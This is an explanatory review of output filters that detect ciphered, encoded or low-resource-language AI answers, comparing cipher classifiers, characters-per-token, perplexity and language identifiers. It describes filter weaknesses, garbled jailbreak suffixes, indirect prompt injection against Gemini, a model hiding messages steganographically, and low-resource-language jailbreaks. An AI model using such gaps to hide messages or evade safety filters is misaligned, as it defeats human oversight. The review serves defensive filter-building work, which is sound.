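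Unicity distance indicates when a unique solution exists, not how hard it is to find. Leierzopf and colleagues cite an estimate from the American Cryptogram Association, a society of cipher hobbyists, that its ciphers take between 40 and 220 characters to break. The difficulty also depends on the plaintext's language. *Rashid* (2026) tested a language model on substitution ciphers with an unknown key. The model consistently guessed that Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French plaintexts were English, and its attempted solutions scored below 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text. Stronger models may do better, but a builder who wants to decode private alphabets should test a dedicated solver with letter statistics for each language it has to cover.

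### Classifiers that identify the type of cipher

Researchers studying historical documents have trained classifiers to identify the cipher used in an unknown text, mostly from the statistics above. Nuhn and Knight (2014) point out in *Cipher Type Detection* that anyone can produce unlimited labelled training examples by enciphering ordinary text with random keys. Builders of output filters can do the same. Nuhn and Knight's classifier chose among 50 cipher types and was right for 58.5% of 305 published puzzles.

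Leierzopf and colleagues raised the accuracy to 80.24% on 55 ciphers plus plaintext, using texts of exactly 100 letters. They selected 20 measurements by testing which ones improved the result, including the index of coincidence and the letter-pair score. They left out chi-squared, which probably didn't help because the classifier also received the individual letter frequencies from which it is calculated. Their follow-up, *Detection of Classical Cipher Types with Feature-Learning Approaches* (2021), combined such classifiers with neural networks that take the raw letters as input, and reached 82.78%.

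Much of the remaining error doesn't matter for a filter, which doesn't need to tell two obscure ciphers apart. *Enhancing Classical Cipher Type Detection* (Bastian, Esslinger and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the same software on 60 ciphers plus plaintext. The software identified the exact type 75.82% of the time and the correct group, out of 12 broad groups, 93.52% of the time.

Text length has a large effect on such results. Krishna (2019), in *Classifying Classic Ciphers using Machine Learning*, varied the length of text encrypted with four types of cipher: simple substitution, Vigenère, one that reorders columns of text, and one that replaces letters in pairs. *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* (2023) also varied length, but for the output of wartime cipher machines, which is much harder to classify. Artley and Mehdiyev (2023), in *CipherSniffer*,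 used short news summaries, both in plain English and transformed in five ways, including substitution and reversal.

| Source | What the classifier had to tell apart | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna | Four classical ciphers | 10 | AUC 0.87 |
| Krishna | The same | 200 | AUC 1.00 |
| Artley and Mehdiyev | Five disguises and plain English | 177 on average | 99.0% correct |
| Leierzopf and colleagues | 55 classical ciphers and plaintext | 100 | 80.2% correct |
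| *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* | Wartime machine ciphers | 50 | 52.7% correct |
| *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* | The same | 300 | 68.5% correct |
| *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* | The same | 1,000 | 78.1% correct |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ so much in difficulty, but within each task, accuracy rises with length. Krishna's AUC of 0.87 at ten characters comes from a test in which all four classes were ciphers, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary ten-character strings such a classifier would flag.

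The wartime study also found that the choice of input matters when answers vary in length. A classifier that used counts of letter pairs lost accuracy gradually as the texts got shorter. A neural network that read the letters in sequence fell from 93.8% at 1,000 characters to 20.1%, no better than guessing, at 950, then recovered to 69.9% at 500. The network needed retraining for each length, and the experimenters had not tuned those later versions. A classifier that uses counts is more practical because it can handle any length once trained.

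Artley and Mehdiyev's results are the most relevant to a filter because their test included ordinary text. Their best classifier recognised every substitution cipher and every plain English summary, and had most trouble with reversed text, of which it identified 90.65%. But the test contained only about 417 plain summaries, and zero errors in 417 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.7%, or 7,000 false alarms in a million answers. The summaries were also cleaner than chat answers, which contain many words with characters other than the letters a to z. Artley and Mehdiyev had removed all such words from the summaries and put the rest in lower case.

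A classifier with a fixed list of ciphers also mislabels types it has never seen, as Bastian and colleagues acknowledge, because it assigns each one to a type it knows. If it picks "plaintext", the filter lets the encoded text through. A filter should keep measuring how far a text is from normal English even if it also has a classifier, because that test needs no list of ciphers.

Bastian and colleagues also asked general language models to identify the cipher. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was correct 19.3% of the time on the full list and at best 58.3% of the time on the 12 groups. Longer ciphertexts did not improve its accuracy. The model is now old, so these results should not be taken as a limit on current ones. Even so, there seems to be little reason for a builder to pay for a large model to count letters when the specialised software takes a fraction of a second.

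Letter-frequency analysis does not extend to modern encryption such as AES, which is designed to produce random-looking output and would normally appear in an answer as base64 or hexadecimal. In *ACTS*, Ibrahim and Salama (2026) tested classifiers on seven kinds of modern ciphertext. A classifier trained on byte measurements identified 69.2% of samples, compared with 30.8% for language models that saw only the ciphertext. But its strongest clues were structural, such as file size, rather than byte frequencies.

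### Where letter statistics fail

A short enciphered passage can go undetected in a long answer. If the ROT13 sentence about the train sits inside 1,000 letters of English that match the expected frequencies exactly, it raises chi-squared for the whole answer by only about 5, which is less than the normal variation between texts. A detector therefore has to score the answer in overlapping windows of, say, 100 letters. Scoring fewer letters at a time makes each score noisier, and a long answer contains many windows, any of which can trigger a false alarm.

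Ordinary text in another language can look like a substitution cipher, because its letter frequencies are also uneven and don't match those of English. French has an index of coincidence of about 0.078, and 200 letters of it would score roughly 120 on chi-squared. The same length of English in ROT13 would score about 1,000, so the size of the score helps to tell them apart, but identifying the language first is safer. A list of Polish surnames in an English answer can also push chi-squared very high, because the letter "z" makes up 5.6% of Polish text and only 0.07% of English.

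Program code repeats the same keywords and abbreviations, and its letter frequencies depend on the programming language as much as on English. A DNA sequence is an extreme case because it uses only four letters, so its index of coincidence is about 0.25 or more and its chi-squared is very large. An upper limit on the index removes such sequences, but there's no equally simple rule for code.

Foxon (2025), in *Machine learning for text classification in classical cryptography*, trained classifiers on 15 statistical properties to separate English from three kinds of gibberish in strings of 87 letters. The best classifiers were about 94% accurate, but they were least accurate on real English. When Foxon plotted the texts, letters drawn at random in English proportions were the hardest to separate from English by eye. This fits the formulas, which give such gibberish the same expected index of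 coincidence and chi-squared as English. Telling the two apart requires letter pairs or a dictionary.

A partial substitution is harder to catch than a full one. If a rule exchanges only the vowels, the example becomes "thi treon lievis thi stetoun et sivin tunoght". The index is still 0.094, chi-squared rises only from 25 to about 32, and 10 of the 30 letter pairs are still common. By these measures the text is close to normal English, but almost any reader would notice something wrong, and a dictionary check would flag it because none of the eight words is English.

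A code that replaces whole words, such as "water the tulips" for "meet at noon", also passes the dictionary check, however long the message is.

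## Counting tokens and measuring perplexity

Every language model has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Common words usually become one token each, while unfamiliar strings break into several, so a detector can count tokens to measure how unfamiliar a text is. This is a rough substitute for checking the words against a dictionary. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, works less well than token counting on encoded text, though it seems more sophisticated.

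### Byte-pair encoding

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a large training text. It starts with single characters or, in most current models, with the 256 possible bytes. It then repeats two steps until the vocabulary reaches the planned size:

1. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text.
2. Turn the most frequent pair into a new token, and replace the pair with it wherever it occurs.

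Suppose the training text contains only the words "train" (five times), "in" (four times), "rain" (three times) and "ran" (twice). The pair "i" and "n" occurs 12 times, so "in" becomes the first new token. The second is "ra", with 10 occurrences. In the third round, "ra" and "in" combine into "rain", with 8 occurrences, and in the fourth, "t" and "rain" combine into the single token "train", with 5.

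The tokenizer later applies the same merges, in the same order, to any text it receives. In ROT13, "train" becomes "genva", which contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays split into five letters. A real tokenizer learns from far more text and would probably have tokens for fragments such as "gen" and "va", but not for the whole string.

*CASHEWS* (2026) describes a tool that prepares program code for malware checks by language models. In its example, "Hello World" is two tokens, while the shorter string "_0x50e6", the kind of variable name found in deliberately obscured JavaScript, is six.

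Digits break up even more. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a Chinese open model, gives every digit its own token. The leetspeak sentence "7h3 7r41n 134v35 47 n00n" has 14 digits and six separated letters, so its 24 characters make at least 20 tokens. The plaintext makes only five if each word has its own token. In binary text, the eight digits that encode one letter make exactly eight tokens with the tokenizer in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which also separates digits.

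### The characters-per-token filter

Zychlinski and Kainan turned this side effect into a detector. It divides the length of a text in characters by its number of tokens and flags the text if the result is below a threshold. They illustrate it with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the English into 128 tokens and a Caesar cipher version, with every letter moved three places along the alphabet, into 294:

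613 / 128 = 4.79 characters per token

613 / 294 = 2.09 characters per token

Their threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the speech and flags the ciphertext. It needs no key or list of ciphers, and it takes very little compute. A provider can use any tokenizer with a suitable threshold, so it doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer.

For the full test, they took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each one in five ways: base64, eight-digit binary, the Caesar cipher, leetspeak and reversed text. They then chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers. Accuracy was above 99% for every encoding with every tokenizer.

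Accuracy counts missed ciphertext and false alarms together, but the results allow an estimate of each. For any one tokenizer, accuracy was identical on base64, binary, Caesar and leetspeak. The filter therefore probably caught almost all the encoded prompts and made its errors on the ordinary prompts, which were the same in all four comparisons. Ordinary prompts made up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% means that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them.

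| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, four encodings | Accuracy, reversed text | Implied false-positive rate | Implied share of reversed prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The true-positive rate is excellent, but the false-positive rate is less impressive than "above 99%" suggests, since a million ordinary texts would produce roughly 4,000 to 12,000 false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan also report a combined accuracy of up to 99.9% for all five encodings, but this is measured on five encoded prompts for every ordinary one, so a filter that flagged everything would score 83%.

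### Would it work on real answers?

Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. This is bad practice, but it can hardly have inflated the results much, because they fitted only one number on about 120,000 texts. A more serious problem is that their ordinary texts may not resemble the answers a deployed filter would see. They are all English prompts. About 36% come from a collection about Science On a Sphere, a globe-shaped museum display, and another 24% from instructions about the video game Dota 2. Program code and chemical notation do not appear as separate classes.

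The measurements by Zhang, Tong and colleagues help to fill this gap, although they were studying how models learn single bytes and not testing a detector. They ran three recent tokenizers on large public collections and counted bytes per token, which for English is almost the same as characters per token:

| Text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
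| Real chats, prompts and answers together | 4.43 | 4.61 | 4.36 |
| Program code | 3.47 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Mathematics | 3.28 | 3.63 | 3.57 |

Reassuringly, the chats score much like other English text even though they include model answers. Code and mathematics score about 20% to 25% lower than English web pages. Their averages are still above Zychlinski and Kainan's thresholds, but an average over a whole collection is a poor guide to individual answers, some of which will score well below that average.

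Answers full of numbers are the most likely to fall below the characters-per-token threshold. With a tokenizer that separates digits, English prose that averages 4.43 characters per token drops below the Qwen 3 threshold of 2.69 once digits make up roughly a fifth of the characters. A table of prices or election results could easily contain that many. Chemistry answers with many formulas are also at risk, since the formula for glucose, C6H12O6, makes seven tokens from seven characters.

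Grouping digits causes the opposite problem, because text encoded as numbers can go undetected. MiniMax's tokenizer puts up to three digits in a token, so a long number averages almost three characters per token, which is above all four of Zychlinski and Kainan's thresholds. Developers using such a tokenizer should check long runs of digits separately, for example by trying to decode them.

For code, the obvious remedy is a separate threshold set on ordinary code. Exempting code altogether would be a mistake, since a model can put any text inside a code block. Ordinary Arabic and Chinese also score low. Thresholds need resetting whenever the tokenizer changes, because a larger vocabulary usually contains longer tokens. Qwen 3's tokenizer has about 151,000 tokens, and Qwen3.8's has about 248,000.

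A detector should also run the tokenizer on the finished text instead of counting the tokens that the model generated. The two counts can differ because a model can write "train" as "tr" and "ain" even if its vocabulary contains the whole word. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack that runs up a provider's costs by inducing a model to write in such fragments. A filter that counted generated tokens could flag plain English written this way as encoded.

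### Short passages and sliding windows

As with letter frequencies, a short encoded passage can go undetected in a long answer. With the figures from the King example, the average number of characters per token falls below GPT-4o's threshold only when about half of the characters are ciphertext. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also propose calculating this average over a sliding window of, say, five tokens. In their demonstration, the score drops where a base64 string interrupts ordinary text.

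The paper shows this on one example and gives no false-positive rate, which is a serious omission because five tokens is very short. At Gemma 3's threshold of 2.81 characters per token, the filter flags any five-token window with 14 characters or fewer, such as "It is up to us", which has 14 including spaces. If 1% of ordinary windows fell below the threshold, and the 200 separate windows in a 1,000-token answer were independent, the filter would flag 87% of such answers.

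Whole answers can be short too. Zychlinski and Kainan report that their filter works on texts of only about three tokens, but "It is 5 km." has 11 characters and at least five tokens. That is at most 2.2 characters per token, which is below every threshold in their table. A longer window would be safer. A window of thirty tokens could still detect one encoded sentence, since it holds about 60 characters of Caesar cipher text. The threshold should be based on the lowest-scoring window in each of many ordinary answers, because the detector will compare each new answer's lowest score with the threshold.

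### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a text has *t* tokens and the model gives token *xᵢ* the probability *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁) after reading the earlier ones, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁) )

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable.

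Windowed perplexity uses the same formula on a run of *w* tokens, starting at token *j*:

PPLⱼ = exp( −(1/*w*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁) ), for *i* from *j* to *j* + *w* − 1

The detector then takes the highest value in the text. Suppose an answer contains 190 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 10 strange ones with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole answer is only about 26, but a ten-token window over the strange part scores 5,000.

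Short texts can have extreme perplexity scores for trivial reasons, such as one extra letter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) measured a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Changing "good" to "goodd" raised it to 1,045.

### Garbled prompts in 2023

Researchers began using perplexity filters for language models in 2023 to stop a different kind of attack. An automated search could find a string of nonsense that made a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested one filter on whole prompts and another on ten-token windows. Each filter's threshold was the highest score among a set of harmful requests in plain English. Both filters caught virtually all the garbled prompts,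 but they also flagged ordinary instructions, on average 6% with the whole-prompt filter and 9% with the windowed one. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that rejects prompts outright.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that nearly 90% of their garbled prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, though many of these were very short. They therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, which caught 355 of 359 garbled prompts in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. The best simple perplexity threshold they found was about 1,000, which the misspelled sentence "This film is goodd" would exceed. They suggested trying the method on ciphers and base64 but did not do so.

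*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) helps to explain why perplexity detects nonsense so well. It found that perplexity almost perfectly separated real users' questions from the garbled strings that some developers use to identify their own models. If nonsense consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of *V*, every text of *n* tokens has the same probability, 1/*Vⁿ*. The best statistical test compares that probability with the one the language model assigns. For texts of the same length, the result therefore depends only on perplexity, so no other test can do better. Perplexity doesn't have this advantage on encoded answers, because their tokens aren't random.

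A perplexity filter can fail even against garbled attacks if the text is only partly garbled. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies malicious instructions placed in emails and other material that a model reads. It reports that perplexity worked extremely well against an automated search that produces unreadable strings. But in the main tests on Gemini 2.0, the same kind of search succeeded 97.8% of the time with a perplexity filter in place. The published example of such an attack on Gemini 2.0 is mostly readable English with a short garbled ending, which may explain the difference.

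### Why encoded answers can have low perplexity

Zychlinski and Kainan compared the two measures on their encoded prompts, calculating perplexity with small versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones, but adding characters per token did. They present this comparison only in plots, without an accuracy or AUC, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, though there are good reasons to expect one.

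Perplexity is an average per token, and encoding often produces many tokens that are individually easy to predict. Binary text is the extreme case. If each digit is a separate token and the model recognises the pattern, each token has only two plausible values, so the perplexity is about 2 or less, which is lower than for most English prose.

A model that can read the cipher causes a related problem. Suppose that the 128 tokens of the King passage have a perplexity of 20, and that the scoring model follows the Caesar cipher as easily as plain English. The ciphertext is then no more surprising in total than the plaintext, but that surprise is spread over 294 tokens, so the perplexity falls to

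20^(128/294) = 3.7

A scoring model that can read the cipher can give the text a low perplexity score, while one that can't read it at all will give a high score. A model that partly follows the cipher could give almost any score in between. Perplexity therefore depends on the scoring model's skill as well as the strangeness of the text, so using a stronger model may make the detector worse.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes part of the problem. The average surprise per character is

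log PPL / characters per token

If the English and Caesar versions both had a perplexity of 20, their surprise per character would be 0.63 and 1.44. A filter using perplexity alone could not tell them apart, but surprise per character is more than twice as high for the Caesar version. This probably explains part of the improvement that Zychlinski and Kainan saw when they added characters per token. Surprise per character doesn't help if the scoring model decodes the cipher perfectly, because both versions then have the same value. The token count still differs, which is a reason to keep it as a separate measurement.

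Neither measure helps detect a fluent code such as "water the tulips", which has few tokens and low perplexity. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) tested a subtler version, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote sentences from a novel so that each secretly indicated a colour. The intended reader recovered 95.7% of the colours. The researchers then had a model paraphrase the sentences, which destroyed much of the message. They compared the encoded sentences with their paraphrases using Binoculars, a score based on the perplexities of two models.

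The encoded texts averaged 1.65 and the paraphrases 1.34. With 300 pairs, that difference is highly significant, but the standard deviations were 1.23 and 0.73, so the scores overlap heavily. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUC would be only about 0.59. This estimate is rough because the scores are skewed and the paraphrases still carried part of the message, but it shows that a measure can have a tiny *p*-value and still be a poor detector. On another set of covert encodings, discussed below with trained classifiers, perplexity had an AUC of 0.518, hardly better than guessing.

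Plenty of harmless text also has high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for code, mathematical expressions, misspellings and words from other languages, especially in short prompts. The Gemini report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false positives, and that no single threshold and window size may suit every topic. The characters-per-token filter has trouble with much the same kinds of text, so requiring both measures to agree may remove fewer false positives than hoped.

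Perplexity has an advantage over counting tokens when a text's words are intact but in the wrong order. "Noon at leaves train the" contains the same common words as "The train leaves at noon", so its characters per token barely change. But the order is very unusual, so its perplexity under a language model is generally higher. A builder who expects reordered text has some reason to calculate perplexity as well.

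### N-gram perplexity and other refinements

A perplexity filter doesn't have to use a neural network. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) replaces it with a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of a token depends only on the one before it:

*p*(*xᵢ* | *xᵢ*₋₁) = count(*xᵢ*₋₁, *xᵢ*) / count(*xᵢ*₋₁)

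Such a table must also give a small nonzero probability to pairs that never occurred. The filter calculates perplexity over eight-token windows and rejects text above 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of natural text. Counting sequences longer than pairs gave worse results, probably because even a trillion tokens contain too few examples of most of them.

Looking up a pair takes much less computation than running a language model, and the table shows exactly which pairs raised the score. The table also can't learn a cipher from context, so ciphertext made of rare fragments should stay surprising throughout, however capable language models become. Binary digits would still be a weakness, since "0" and "1" often follow each other in ordinary text. The paper concerns jailbreak prompts, so anyone building a detector would have to measure the detection rate on encoded answers before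 relying on this method.

A detector can also locate the strange passage within a text. Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, score individual tokens with a small model and look for runs of surprising tokens. A rare surname would then count for less than a run of odd tokens, and the detector could pass only the suspicious part to a decoder.

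A perplexity threshold for flagging model responses should be set using model responses. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this when testing whether perplexity could reveal manipulated responses. It used ten-token windows and set the threshold so that at most 5% of unmanipulated responses exceeded it. A 5% false positive rate is acceptable in an experiment but far too high for a busy service.

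*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) matches its harmless prompts to its attacks in perplexity so that easy, ordinary text does not inflate the detector's results. A further test uses harmless prompts chosen to have higher perplexity than the attacks. Someone building a detector for model outputs can similarly test it on difficult but harmless answers, such as source code, chemical formulas and tables of figures.

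## Recognising answers in low-resource languages

Millions of people write Zulu or Burmese every day and expect a model to reply in the same language, so an answer in either is not suspicious in itself. The problem is that the output filter may not be able to process the language. A detector therefore has to identify the answer's language and determine whether the filter can classify text in that language.

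### Separating other scripts from encoded text

Because ordinary Chinese and Arabic can score as low as ciphertext on characters per token, Zychlinski and Kainan propose adding a second tokenizer, the one from GPT-2, which learned its vocabulary mostly from English. The test decodes each of its tokens separately, adds up the lengths of the results and divides by the length of the text:

ratio = Σ length(decode(*t*)) / length(text)

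UTF-8 stores most Chinese characters as three bytes and Arabic letters as two. GPT-2's tokenizer has few tokens for these combinations of bytes, so it often splits a character across several tokens. A token that holds only part of a character decodes to a placeholder symbol, which still counts as one character. The Chinese for "how are you?", 你好吗, has three characters but becomes six tokens. The decoded lengths of these tokens add up to at least six, so the ratio of their total to the length of the original text is at least 2. In plain English, base64 or leetspeak, each token decodes to exactly the characters it covers, so the ratio is 1.

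A filter can then disregard a low characters-per-token score when the ratio is well above 1. The threshold needs some margin because an emoji can also raise the ratio slightly. Zychlinski and Kainan tried the test only on Chinese and Arabic and left out encoded text in those scripts. Exempting everything with a high ratio would also exempt encoded text such as Arabic written backwards. A program can get much the same information without a tokenizer by looking up each character's script in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters.

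Neither method helps with low-resource languages in Latin script. In Swahili, "the train leaves at noon" is "treni inaondoka saa sita mchana". Its 31 characters are all plain ASCII, so the ratio is exactly 1, as it is for base64. If the main tokenizer was trained on little Swahili, the filter could mistake the sentence for a cipher. The same can happen with Zulu, Xhosa and Shona. To avoid flagging answers in these languages, the detector has to identify the language.

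### How language identification works

Many identifiers rely on character n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring characters. The three-letter runs in "inaondoka" are "ina", "nao", "aon", "ond", "ndo", "dok" and "oka". Some of these are common in Swahili and rare in English, so a program can recognise the language from a sentence or two without knowing any of the words. A typical identifier works like this:

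1. Put the text in lower case and remove digits and punctuation.
2. Break it into n-grams, often keeping whole words as well.
3. Look up a learned list of numbers for each piece and average the lists.
4. Calculate a score *zₖ* for each language *k* from the average. A linear classifier does this with one weighted sum per language, while a neural one adds further layers.
5. Convert the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

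*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

Suppose an identifier covers only Swahili, Zulu and English, and scores a sentence 5, 3 and 1 for them. The confidences are then about 87%, 12% and 2%. If a line of ROT13 scored −1, −3 and −5, the confidences would be the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. High confidence therefore means only that one language fits better than the others on the list, even if none of them fits well. A detector still needs a separate check for encoding, such as a dictionary or letter-pair table for the language that the identifier chose.

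### Accuracy on rare languages and messy text

Developers usually report identification accuracy as F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that really are in that language) and recall (the share of texts in that language that receive the label):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Language identifiers can score highly on clean text. *ConLID* (2025) reports that GlotLID-M, an open identifier, has an F1 of 97 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences in 199 languages and 89 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 360 languages.

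Web pages are much harder. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had volunteers, mostly native speakers, label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. They tested eight identifiers on these lines and on older test sets. The table gives F1 for four of them, averaged over the languages that each one supports:

| Identifier | Translated sentences | Social media | Web text | Languages supported in the web test |
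|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 96 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 84.9 | 72.6 | 74 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 79.3 | 68 |

CLD2's lead on web text comes partly from attempting fewer languages. On 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7 across all the test sets combined. Even so, good results on clean text don't carry over to the web. For many rare languages, the only training text is religious, often the Bible, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that GlotLID's high score on Bible text reflects this. A chat answer is probably tidier than a web page, but one about chemistry or computing is very different from scripture.

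A specialised program can identify languages better than a large general model. On African languages, GlotLID scored 90.6 and GPT-5 scored 66.6, although the test's overlap with GlotLID's training text may account for part of the difference. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports that CommonLingua, a very small identifier that supports 61 African languages, has since outperformed larger systems on the same web test.

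A filter's most dangerous mistake is to label a low-resource language as English, because the answer then goes to an English harm filter without being flagged as unusual. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an older language identifier, langid.py, to remove stray English lines from their data, but had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Nigerian Pidgin because it mistook them for English too often.

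An identifier can also mislabel other text as a low-resource language, and because few answers are in such languages, these errors can outnumber the correct labels. GlotLID's false-positive rate on the 76 shared languages averaged 0.1% per language. If one answer in 10,000 is in Zulu, and the identifier wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as Zulu, about ten out of eleven answers labelled Zulu will be in another language. The actual false-positive rate may be lower because most real traffic is in English and other well-covered languages, but a builder should measure it before attaching any penalty to the label.

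A short text may fit more than one language. "Saya makan nasi" ("I eat rice") is correct in both Malay and Indonesian. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying their language was often meaningless, so their scores don't cover one-word replies. To test short sentences, a builder could use Tatoeba, a large collection of sentences written by volunteers, as *What Language is This?* (2026) does. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) found that closely related languages need their own test sets, since a good overall average can hide confusion between them. It got its best precision by combining its top choice with GlotLID's.

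Mixed languages and unusual scripts are harder to assess. Some lines in the web test contain several languages with none dominant, and these appear once under each label, so an identifier that gives one answer can't be right on every copy. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also removed the script name from each label before scoring, so their averages don't show whether an identifier recognises Hindi in Latin letters as well as in Devanagari, the usual script. A service with many Indian users would have to collect its own examples to test this.

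### Which languages can harm filters read?

Knowing the language is useful only if the builder also knows how well the harm filter works in that language. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on conversations in which the assistant's replies either follow or break a written safety policy. GPT-5 wrote the policies from questions by experts in six African countries, two other models wrote the conversations, and Google Translate put both into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for six of the 15 models. The last, DeepSeek-3.1, is a general model, and the others are guard models, which are specialised safety classifiers.

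| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

A program that flagged everything would score about 67 if the test set stayed roughly balanced, since each question produced one compliant and one violating conversation. Against that baseline, only the last two rows show much ability to judge African-language text. With everything in the local language, the average error rate was 24% for Swahili but 44% for Nyanja, which is spoken in Malawi. Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English, which is an easy change for a builder to make.

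*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on prompts in ten African languages. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1 or lower on a set with about equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, where guessing would score about 50. General models did better than the guard models.

Targeted training helps. *SEA-Guard* (2026) compares guard models on answers in Southeast Asian languages. The smallest version of PolyGuard had an AUC of 0.78 in English but only 0.43 in Burmese and 0.48 in Tagalog, no better than guessing. SEA-Guard-4B, built for the region, reached 0.88 in English and 0.84 in Burmese. However, it also flagged 21–28% of safe answers in every language, far too many for a filter that blocks answers automatically.

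A multilingual filter can score well on average and still perform badly in one language. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports an average F1 of 83.1 over 17 languages for its multilingual answer filter, five points above the best earlier model on the same labels. But the filter missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. Its Hindi F1 of 64.2 and this miss rate together imply a precision of about 55%, so nearly half of its Hindi flags were wrong. These results may somewhat overstate the filter's performance, because Lenin and colleagues based some training examples on its failures on this same benchmark.

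A list of supported languages is weak evidence that a filter works in all of them. *CREST* (2025), for example, describes a filter for 100 languages that was trained on only 13, on the assumption that what it learns will carry over to related ones. That may be a sensible way to build a filter, but a deployer still needs test results for each language in which it plans to use the filter.

### Rare languages and refusals since 2023

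A rare language can also make the model itself less likely to refuse. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. People still quote this result, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, repeated the basic method with Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven newer models. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the single prompts in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in Zulu. An earlier team had recorded 83.49% for Swahili on GPT-3.5. The test used only 47 prompts, so it could easily miss small differences between languages. Long conversations still worked well, but translation wasn't the reason, since people who conducted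 them themselves succeeded 88% of the time in English and 62% in Zulu.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Most models appeared in four sampling settings, so the 22 configurations represent fewer separate models, and 16 of them were versions of Grok. The result still contradicts the idea that a rarer language always weakens refusals.

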